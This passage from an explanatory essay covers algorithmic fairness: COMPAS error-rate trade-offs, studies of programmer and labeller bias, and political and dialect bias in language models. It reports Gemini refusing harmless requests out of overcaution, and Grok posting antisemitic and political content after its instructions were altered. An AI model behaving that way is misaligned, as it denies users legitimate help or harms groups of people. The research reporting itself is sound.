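In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people differ only in their base rate, which is the share who re-offend. In both groups, the algorithm flags 60% of those who will re-offend, and 60% of the people it flags do re-offend.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who re-offend | 500 | 300 |
| Re-offenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
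| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who do not re-offend | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not re-offend | 500 | 700 |
| False alarm rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% |

The algorithm is equally good at finding re-offenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. Yet a person who will not re-offend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, because that group has more false alarms and fewer people who will not re-offend.

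Chouldechova puts the relationship in a formula. If *p* is the base rate, *v* the share of flagged people who re-offend, and *h* the share of re-offenders who are flagged, then

false alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *h*.

If a program's flags are equally reliable for two groups and it flags the same share of re-offenders in each, but the groups re-offend at different rates, its false alarm rates have to differ. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants re-offended, so an imperfect program whose flags were equally reliable for both groups could not have had both equal false alarm rates and equal miss rates.

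Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for scores, which they treat as probabilities between 0 and 1. They ask for calibration in each group. They also ask that people who will re-offend have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who won't. Call those two averages *y* and *x*. In a calibrated group the scores add up to the number of people who re-offend, so

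(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which gives *x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

With a base rate of 50%, *x* equals 1 − *y*. With a base rate of 30%, it equals three-sevenths of 1 − *y*. The same *x* and *y* can satisfy both equations only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the algorithm is never wrong. An algorithm that makes mistakes can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have the same base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a method can nearly meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge's private estimates.

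Northpointe and ProPublica were therefore each right by their own measure. Northpointe measured how many of the people COMPAS flagged went on to re-offend, which is what a judge reading a score wants to know. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not re-offend had been flagged, which matters to a defendant who will not re-offend. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that both can appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. The principle does not specify whether two people are alike when they have the same risk or when they go on to do the same thing.

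### What the error rates cost, and what they measure

The harm from a false alarm depends on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged defendants the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not have re-offended, the difference between two groups' average sentences is then the gap between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the gap between the groups' false alarm rates. If those sentences were 12 months and six months, ProPublica's figures would mean that Black defendants who would not have re-offended served about 1.3 months longer on average than their white counterparts. If a flag instead led to a place on a training scheme, the same errors would favour Black defendants.

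Criminal records explain only part of the difference in false alarms. Among defendants who did not re-offend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for white people. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

If a flag had to stay as reliable for Black defendants as for white ones, cutting the Black false alarm rate to the white level would mean missing about 70% of Black re-offenders. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to give up equal reliability, for instance by using a different cut-off for each race. Defenders of the consistency argument will object that two people with the same risk would then be treated differently because of their race.

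They can also point out that some ways of lowering a false alarm rate are bad. In the worked example, police could bring another 500 people from the first group to court who pose no risk. If the algorithm flags none of them, the group's false alarm rate falls from 40% to 20%, but the 200 people with false alarms are no better off, and 500 others have been arrested needlessly. Goel argues more generally that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

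Both sides' figures count arrests rather than crimes, as do the records of Ann and Bob, who lived in differently policed neighbourhoods. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not re-offending probably did re-offend. Even if a court found COMPAS perfectly calibrated to arrests, it would not know whether COMPAS was calibrated to crime. If the base rates differ partly because of policing, the claim that unequal results reflect unequal facts is only partly true.

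### Hedden's coins

Hedden thinks that most proposed measures of fairness are not requirements of fairness. He lists 11 and constructs a plainly fair algorithm that fails ten of them. He therefore disagrees with the many scholars who read the impossibility proofs as showing that fair prediction is out of reach.

In his example, everyone receives a random coin and goes to a random room, A or B. Each coin is weighted and labelled with its chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses the label as its score and predicts heads for any coin labelled above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has ten with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels indicate, ten people in each room get heads.

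| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarm rate | 30% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that come true | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions overall | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

People in room B seem to have no grounds for complaint. The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the one relevant fact about each person, and no other method would predict as well. It makes more mistakes in room B because more of the coins there are close to even. The base rates are equal, so they don't explain the difference. Of the 11 measures, the algorithm satisfies only calibration. It violates Northpointe's measure, the reliability of a flag, as well as ProPublica's, so the example supports Flores and his colleagues more than it supports Northpointe.

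Hedden also defends calibration because, without it, the same score could be different evidence about people in different groups. A score of 0.7 might go with a 70% chance for one group and a 50% chance for another. But he says only that calibration may be necessary, and he doubts that it is sufficient. To see why, suppose that in every ethnic group in a district, half the people have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and half have a 50% chance. A lender that looks only at addresses gives them all a score of 0.7 and refuses them all. The scores are calibrated, since 70% of each group would repay. But the lender has turned away good customers whom it could have identified from their bill payments, and it may have chosen to ignore those payments because of who lives there.

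Hedden's argument works on its own terms, because one counterexample is enough to show that a measure isn't necessary for fairness. It doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, and Hedden doesn't claim that it does. In the example, people get their coins by chance, and the label is obviously the right thing to use. But a defendant's arrests and housing may themselves reflect racial injustice, and people disagree about whether a court should consider them. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates can be evidence that something is wrong.

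He advises separating the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of what people do with it. He compares the problem to a congestion charge, which burdens poor drivers more than rich ones. A city can keep the charge simple and cut taxes for people on low incomes. Similarly, a government could leave a risk score unchanged and reform criminal justice, pay reparations, or set different thresholds for different groups. He concedes that these remedies are often politically impossible, and that there can then be good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself.

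### Replies to Hedden

*People are not coins* (2022) replies that coins are the wrong model, because morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. The label on a coin describes that coin, whereas COMPAS infers what a defendant will do from what other people with similar answers did. Fairness may therefore require a measure for COMPAS that it doesn't require for coins. It isn't unjust that rain is more likely at one person's picnic than at another's, but a defendant can reasonably ask why strangers' conduct should count against her.

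Other philosophers object that the rooms in Hedden's example are unlike real social groups, because nobody has a history of oppression as a member of room B. David Grant points out that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, such as an address in a prosperous area, so those who are low-risk have trouble proving it. This would give a harmless defendant from a poor district a complaint that nobody in room B has. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonably burdening everyone else. Hedden's algorithm would pass that test because nobody could improve it, but someone would have to try improving a real program to find out whether it passes.

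Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to show that both sides' measures can be satisfied at once. He proposes comparing people who match in every relevant respect except race, such as Black and white defendants of the same age with the same record. If race itself makes no difference to re-offending, the matched groups have the same base rate and the measures no longer conflict. Critics doubt that anyone can isolate race this way. They argue that low income and frequent contact with the police are part of what it is to be Black in America, so matching people on these removes some of what the comparison was supposed to measure.

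Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King hold that unfairness consists in caring more about one group than another, and they look for signs of it in the ratio of false alarms to misses. COMPAS produced 805 false alarms and 532 misses for Black defendants, about three to two. For white defendants it produced 349 and 461, about three to four. On the face of it, the program gave less weight to avoiding false alarms when the defendant was Black. But Deborah Hellman warns that this ratio also depends on the base rate, so a difference is only a reason to investigate. In the worked example, one group has 200 false alarms and 200 misses and the other has 120 of each, so the ratio shows no sign of unfairness, although the false alarm rates are 40% and 17%.

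Critics have also challenged calibration. Loi and Heitz, in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), argue that violating it is unfair in some cases but not in others. Lily Hu, in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), rejects the idea that calibration makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Every defendant belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated by race may not be calibrated by sex, by age, or among young women with jobs. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group.

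In the Broward County data, for example, COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high score re-offended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who read the same score the same way for everyone would have overestimated women's risk of re-offending. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats such failures as a matter of degree. It measures how much two groups' outcomes differ at each score and notes that a gap gives decision-makers a reason to treat the groups differently.

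This example is a problem for the consistency argument, according to which an algorithm applies one rule to everyone and predicts equally well for every group. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. With that test, scores might have meant the same for both sexes, but the county would have been applying a different rule to each. Hedden discusses a similar conflict, in which the coins have no labels and people know only that those in one room land heads 10% of the time and those in the other 30%. Scores are then calibrated only if they depend on which room a coin is in. If he had to choose, Hedden would be inclined to give up blindness to group membership rather than calibration.

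## Whether it matters who writes the code

Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about which error matters most, so better data could not have ended their dispute over COMPAS. Designers have to take sides on questions like that, and software engineers are not a cross-section of the public. In the United States, most are men, and few are Black or Latino. Critics often conclude that programmers build their own prejudices into their code, and that more diverse teams would write fairer programs.

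### An experiment with 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Biased Programmers?*. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's maths skills from the sort of details found on a job application. Each program then scored 20,000 people who were not in its training data, making 8.2 million predictions in all. The data came from an international survey that tests adults' numeracy, so the researchers knew everyone's real score. About 80% of the engineers were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and the rest were freelancers. Overall, 71% of the engineers were men, 52% were East Asian and 28% were white.

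The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four conditions:

- representative training data;
- training data with a bias against women;
- the biased data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased;
- the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's (2019) preregistered plan, also called *Biased Programmers?*, describes the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" full of people who fit the stereotypes about who is good at maths. Suppose, as an invented example, that among 100 men and 100 women, half of each sex score 300 on the test and half score 200. The sample contains 40 high-scoring and 10 low-scoring men, but 10 high-scoring and 40 low-scoring women. Men in the sample average 280 and women 220, so a program fitted to it predicts a score 60 points lower for a woman, although the sexes do equally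 well in the full group. An engineer who knew how the sample was skewed could count each low-scoring man and high-scoring woman five times, and everyone else one and a quarter times, which would bring both averages back to 250.

Cowgill and colleagues compared the predictions with the real scores. They also ran an audit in which each program scored candidates who were identical except for gender, much as Collier did at St George's. The audit alone would not have been enough, because a program whose engineer had deleted gender would pass even if it still underrated women through a proxy such as occupation.

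### What made the programs biased

Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs, and a third of that benefit came from greater effort. They spent more hours on the task and responded more to the rewards for accuracy, which the researchers had also varied at random. Klein (2020), in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, reports Cowgill's view that both the programmers and the data therefore contributed to the bias. But an engineer who puts in less effort because the data are poor isn't necessarily prejudiced.

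The researchers found no evidence that women, members of ethnic minorities, or engineers with low scores on an implicit association test wrote less biased code than other engineers. The test measures how readily people link men rather than women with careers. VentureBeat misread this result and had to correct its report. The report's web address still contains what was apparently the original headline, that white men are the worst at reducing AI bias.

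Finding no evidence of a difference doesn't show that there was none. The four-page workshop paper gives no effect sizes or margins of error for these comparisons, so readers can't tell how big a difference the experiment could have missed. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, and they were spread over four conditions.

The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their predictions less erratic, but had little effect on bias. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it, but most recipients didn't follow its advice. On average, engineers who received the paper wrote worse programs than those who received only the reminder.

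### What the engineers did not decide

The engineers worked on a narrow part of the design. The researchers had already chosen the target, which mattered so much in the hospital algorithm, and the people in the training data. The labels were test scores, so they didn't depend on anyone's opinion of a worker. The engineers also didn't have to decide what score was high enough for a job.

The incentives also discouraged prejudice. The researchers graded every program, including those trained on biased data, on a representative group of people, so engineers whose programs underrated women lost marks or money. Employers who train a program on their own past decisions and test it on more of those decisions give their engineers no such incentive.

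The conclusion that bias comes mostly from the data also depends on how bad the researchers made the data. If they had left out only a few women at random, the data would have caused little bias, and differences between engineers would have accounted for more of the total. Someone also has to choose a dataset of convenience, which the researchers did here and a manager or an engineer would do in a company.

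The experiment is good evidence against the idea that programmers introduce their own prejudices into a model while working towards a target someone else has set. It is much less informative about people who set the target themselves, as Franglen did at St George's.

### What men and women consider fair

If designers' identity matters, it should affect the decisions that the experiment did not let engineers make. Pierson (2017), in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, asked people about several of these decisions. One question was whether a program that recommends courses to students should use gender if this makes the recommendations more accurate but means that fewer women are pointed towards science. Pierson surveyed 163 people through social media, 573 through a Google survey service, and 87 computer science students before and after an hour-long lecture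 on algorithmic fairness. The table gives men's average answers, then women's, on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means more in favour.

| Question | Social media | Google survey | Students before lecture | Students after lecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use gender to recommend courses? | 2.9, 1.7 | 3.0, 2.5 | 2.1, 1.4 | 2.5, 1.6 |
| Reduce racial disparities in crime prediction at the expense of accuracy? | 3.9, 5.0 | not asked | 4.4, 5.3 | 4.4, 5.0 |
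| Use algorithms instead of judges? | 4.2, 3.7 | not asked | 3.6, 2.8 | 4.6, 3.9 |

The gap on the first question was statistically significant in all four surveys. The gap on racial disparities was significant except after the lecture, and the gap on judges was never quite significant. Men and women did not differ on whether companies should be allowed to keep criminal justice algorithms secret. Male and female students gave similar answers when Pierson asked whether COMPAS was unfair.

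A difference in average opinion need not lead to a different program. Both sexes mostly opposed using gender to recommend courses, so a team of men and a team of women might well have built the same program. But on racial disparities, men in the social media survey averaged just below the midpoint of 4 and women a full point above it, so the make-up of a team could change the decision.

The lecture also raised support for using algorithms over judges by about a point among both men and women, more than the gap between them. To Pierson's surprise, it made students more willing to use gender in recommendations, perhaps because they had learned that a program can use proxies for any variable its designers delete. But the gaps between men and women did not consistently shrink. Pierson recorded opinions and did not observe anyone building an algorithm, so it is unclear how much these views would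 change under pressure from deadlines, managers and clients.

### Labellers' politics and identity

Labellers' views enter a program more directly, because it learns to reproduce their answers. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer found that people who label political texts are more likely to read a sentence as favouring immigration if they think it comes from a left-wing party.

In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024), Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues found a political slant in their own laboratory's program, which scores how positive a Polish text is from 0 to 100. Given only names, the program rated politicians from the opposition Civic Coalition 5.8 points higher than those from the ruling right-wing bloc, after adjusting for gender. When the researchers removed every text that mentioned the politicians from the training data and retrained the program,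 the gap fell to 1.6 points.

Plisiecki and colleagues blame the labellers' politics. That is plausible, but they did not compare labellers of different politics, and the analysis covered only 22 politicians. People may have written angrier tweets about the ruling bloc, in which case the program would have learned the same thing from fair labels. But when the researchers adjusted for the average label on texts about each politician, the gap barely changed. Asked whether the government should reduce income differences, their 15 labellers split evenly between agreement, disagreement and neither.

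Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, compared groups of labellers. They showed 1,000 people pairs of online comments, many of them offensive, that differed mainly in the group they mentioned, such as one religion or another. They asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. Answers varied modestly with age, politics and education, but not significantly with gender or race. For example, if 30% of university graduates had accepted unequal treatment of the comments, about 25% of people who stopped at high school would have.

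The researchers then trained a separate model on each group's labels, this time using the labellers' guesses about what an average American would answer. A model trained on men's labels predicted women's answers slightly better than a model trained on women's labels did, by 62.7% to 62.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Models trained on white labellers also predicted non-white labellers' answers better than models trained on non-white labellers did, by 58.4% to 55.6%. When tested on everyone, the models did differ by the labellers' gender, race and age, so who labelled the data had some effect, but the models did not simply reproduce their group's outlook.

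The clearest effect appears in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), by Ali, Zhao and colleagues. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a language model's replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then adjusted seven language models using one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Using liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised a measure of emotional awareness by about 5 points.

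How designers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. When Ali and colleagues kept every rating, including conflicting ones, toxicity fell by 24 points compared with the original models. It fell by 16 points when they used the majority's view of each reply, and by 4 points when they kept only replies on which all raters agreed. The last reduction was smaller partly because that method left less data, discarding the 85% of replies on which raters disagreed.

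People within a group also disagreed a great deal. Raters of the same sex, race or political outlook had agreement scores between 0.33 and 0.44 when judging toxicity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That may be why researchers get conflicting results when they use demographics to predict a labeller's answers. Lerner and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographic information helped greatly. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) cites another, by Orlikowski and colleagues, in which it did not help a language model.

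### The argument for diverse teams

Cowgill and colleagues did find one advantage in diversity. Two men's programs were more likely to make the same mistakes than a man's and a woman's, so averaging predictions across the sexes improved accuracy. If two programs have errors of the same typical size *s*, and *r* is the correlation between those errors, then

typical error of the average = *s* × √((1 + *r*) / 2).

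If the typical error is 20 points, the average is off by 19 points when the correlation is 0.8 and by 15.5 points when it is 0.2.

VentureBeat took this to mean that diverse teams reduce the chance of compounding biases, but averaging two programs reduces only the mistakes that differ between them. If a man's program and a woman's program both underrate women by 10 points, so does their average, and the experiment gave no reason to think that women's programs underrated women less. Real teams also usually argue and then build one program instead of averaging two, and the experiment did not test what happens when men and women do that together.

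Lerner and colleagues report a similar gain with labellers. They gave each demographic group's model an equal vote, and the combined vote predicted people's answers significantly better for eight of nine groups than a single model trained on everyone's labels. The groups that gained included white people and men. Combining several models often improves predictions however the data are divided, so some of the gain may be unrelated to demography.

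Pierson argues for diversity on the grounds of representation. People can vote against a politician whose policies hurt them, but they can't vote out the designers of an algorithm, and the groups that algorithms often harm are also the least likely to help design them. This argument assumes only that people disagree about what is fair and that those affected should have a say, not that women write less biased code.

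Hiring more women would, by itself, change a team's views fairly little. If team members thought like the people in Pierson's social media sample, and the team's view were the average of theirs, reducing the share of men from 71% to 50% would raise support for reducing racial disparities from 4.2 to about 4.5 out of 7. New members also need the power to make changes, which William Evans lacked at St George's.

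On this evidence, companies have little reason to expect less biased code just because a more diverse team writes it to the same specification. Diversity is more likely to make a difference where people choose the target, decide which errors matter most and judge the labels, though the researchers didn't test this directly. Representative data and a check against real outcomes are more reliable remedies for the kind of bias that Cowgill and colleagues studied.

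Programmers also increasingly leave the coding to language models. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a test in which such models wrote programs for tasks such as credit scoring and assessing employees. When they wrote simple if-then rules, 58.7% of the rules used a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex. When they wrote code to train a machine learning model, 88.3% of the programs included one among the features. These figures measure risk rather than harm, since a designer can use a protected characteristic during training to remove bias, as in the postcode example. But engineers from different backgrounds who accept the same model's code will tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their programs would help little.

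## Language models: values trained in and correlations learned

A language model that writes credit-scoring code gets its habits from two stages of training. It first learns which words go together from an enormous amount of text. Its maker then trains it further to give the kind of answers the company wants. The same model can therefore be biased by both the correlations it learned and its maker's values, and researchers can sometimes separate the two by testing the model before and after this further training.

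### From text to assistant

The first stage, pre-training, is a search for correlations that predict the next word. Suppose "the nurse said that" comes before "she" 80 times in the training text and before "he" 20 times. The best prediction is then an 80% chance of "she", and the model will learn it regardless of anyone's views on who should be a nurse. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue text but is bad at answering questions.

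In post-training, the maker turns the base model into an assistant. People write sample answers for it to imitate, then compare pairs of answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Some makers also write principles for judging answers, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Finally, the maker can put standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before every conversation, and can revise them quickly without changing the model's weights. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a ranking in which the model maker's instructions override those of a business that builds on the model, and the business's instructions override the user's.

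The two stages don't separate values from correlations perfectly. Someone selects the text for pre-training, and the people who compare answers grew up with many of the associations in that text. As the studies of labellers showed, the choice of raters also changes the model.

### Political figures in six languages

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supports. They began with a simple prompt, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. They had also tagged each person with the causes he or she supported or opposed, so they could average the ratings by cause.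 The study has since appeared in npj Artificial Intelligence (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

Western models gave more favorable descriptions of people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. The difference was largest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably, while the Chinese models did so for Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The same model also gave different assessments in different languages.

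Models from companies in the same country also differed. In English, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusivity and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the models' views match "fairly strikingly" what people take their creators' views to be. That fits Google and xAI better than OpenAI and Anthropic. Few people would have guessed from the companies' reputations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini.

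Buyl and colleagues compare the same model in different languages and different models in the same language, such as Gemini and Grok in English. But Google and xAI may have used different text as well as different post-training, and the study can't show which of these caused the differences between their models, or whether anyone intended them. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes, because companies disclose too little. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so some differences could come from how the models interpret text rather than how they write it.

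Buyl and colleagues avoid calling any of the models biased. They doubt there is a neutral position to measure from, and De Bie says that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, a biased system must also unfairly disadvantage a person or group. A warm description of a dictator might do that, but two companies' models can differ without doing so.

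### Whether the leaning comes from the text

An older way to look for political leanings is to give models the quizzes that people take. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 such tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. On most tests, most of the models scored left of centre, though on one, the Nolan Test, most scored in the centre. The leaning may come from post-training, since five base models did not show it, but Rozado calls this part of the results inconclusive. About 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, and a model that answers at random tends to score near the middle. Post-training can produce a leaning, though, since a modest amount of political text was enough to move a model to a chosen part of the spectrum.

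Rozado (2025) warned in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that forcing a model to pick from set answers differs from how people normally use one.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made a cleaner comparison. They took seven companies' models, each in a base version and a chat version, and described conflicts between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace and is shot down. They asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably, and swapped the countries' order and roles. Instead of waiting for a coherent answer, they read off the probability that the model gave to each of the two options. The score is

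log-odds = ln(chance of choosing China ÷ chance of choosing the other country),

so zero means no preference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 as a base model, or odds of about 0.9 to 1. After post-training it scored +2.91, or 18 to 1 in China's favour. Its pre-training text was mostly Chinese, yet the preference appeared only after the later training.

Post-training moved all three Western companies' models against China and three of the four Chinese companies' models towards it. But only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. If each model's direction were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as six to one would happen one time in eight. The models were small, and a base model may have a preference that these questions don't bring out. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether any company wanted the result or produced it by accident while training for something else, such as helpfulness.

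When they told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its score on the question about justified conduct fell from +3.09 to +1.37, which still means odds of about 4 to 1. They also replaced the real countries with invented ones, and Qwen favoured "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least. Nobody at Alibaba can have had a policy on countries that don't exist, so the trained-in preference must have spread through a learned association between the sound of a name and a real country.

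Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, conclude from six studies that governments' control of the media already affects models' output through the training data. In that case a state chose the values, and the company may only have collected the web pages. This doesn't contradict Bladon and Bent, whose scenarios left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, the kind of topics on which Chinese state media have most reason to promote an official position.

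### Google's image generator and Grok's instructions

In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to make pictures of people after users got images of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people. A request for a picture of a person walking a dog doesn't specify the person's race, and Google didn't want everyone to look alike. It was trying to avoid results like those of the face generator behind PULSE, which produced mostly white faces. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was obviously wrong. Raghavan added that the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

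Google had a reasonable aim and a real correlation to correct. Its mistake resembles that of the loan officer whose rule about missed payments also covered an applicant who had been in hospital.

xAI's troubles in 2025 came from standing instructions. In February, users found a line telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had added it without approval, and xAI took it out. In May, Grok began to raise claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that dictated a particular response on a political topic, and promised to publish its instructions from then on.

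In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. The company apologised and blamed a change to Grok's instructions that had been live for 16 hours, not the underlying model. The lines it singled out included instructions not to fear offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering.

These accounts come from the company, which had an interest in blaming a rogue employee or a faulty update. If they are accurate, the two cases had different causes. In May, somebody wrote a political position into the model's instructions. The new instructions in July did not call for antisemitism, but they weakened the model's restraints, and the antisemitic content came from hostile posts and patterns in the training text. Instructions can therefore bring out learned associations as well as suppress them.

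### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that refers to the Gemini episode without naming Google. It gives the altered race of historical figures as an example of the problem. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as the main threat to both qualities.

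The White House budget office (OMB) explained how to apply it in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add the two principles to their procurement rules and give staff a way to report answers that break them. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an account by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the memo bans no particular model. Vendors have to explain how they built, trained and modified their models. National security systems are exempt.

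Implementation has continued through 2026. The Energy Department issued its own version in May. In August, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of a draft contract clause, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued its contract language anyway on 1 October, with some changes. It took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). The Pentagon then issued guidance for its own buyers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

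The government, like any customer, is entitled to specify what it buys, and vendors' disclosures could help outsiders too. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. Buyl and colleagues argue more generally that governments can abuse a demand for neutrality because nobody can define neutrality. A customer who sets requirements is also a designer, so the order gives the government some of the influence over values that it wants to take from companies.

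GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* describes the neutrality rule as a ban on intentionally encoding political or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The rule therefore does not cover a prejudice that a model picked up from its training text without anyone intending it. The order also treats standing instructions as something officials can inspect. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about whether they work, so reading them may give officials a false sense of control.

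### Dialect and word associations

A 2024 study in Nature by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues is the best-known evidence that language models can remain prejudiced after training meant to correct them. The researchers gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the speaker. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. In hypothetical criminal trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written, the models convicted 68.7% of these speakers and 62.1% of the others. When asked openly about Black people, the newer models gave mostly favourable answers. Training on human feedback had improved these answers but not how the models treated the dialect.

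*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) applies a related method to newer models, measuring how strongly they link a Dutch street dialect with names that suggest a migration background. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible link, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while one smaller model, Qwen3-30B, showed hardly any link. Naming the dialect and the ethnic groups openly raised the scores further, the opposite of what Hofmann's work would suggest. But many speakers of the dialect do have a migration background, so a high score may reflect knowledge of who speaks it as much as prejudice against them.

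Word tests of this kind come from psychology. In the version that Bai and colleagues developed for language models, the model gets a shuffled list of words about careers and families and has to attach a man's or a woman's name to each. The score is

share of career words given to men + share of family words given to women − 1.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and an even split gives 0. A model that gives men six of seven career words and women five of seven family words scores 0.57. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the test on 15 stereotypes about race, sex, religion and health, 50 times each, to see whether a model shows less bias when it writes out its reasoning before answering.

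| Models from | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For Anthropic's model, the share of words that went to the stereotypical group fell from about 79% to 59%. It hardly changed for Google's and Meta's models. The OpenAI figures compare two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not explain all of the drop between them.

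Apsel and Jones then tested words that are neutral in meaning but usually appear near negative or positive words, such as "cause", which tends to come before words like "damage". Reasoning did not reduce those associations, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. More likely, it lets a model recognise a stereotype and respond as its maker trained it to.

Recognition also seems to matter in *ImplicitBBQ* (2026). It uses questions that don't give enough information to answer, so the right response is to say so. When the social group was named, commercial models were almost always right. When a characteristic only hinted at the group, the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 97% to 76%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini fell further. The commercial models' wrong answers were less stereotyped than those of the eight open-weight models tested, all of which showed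 more bias when the group was implicit.

### Audits of hiring decisions

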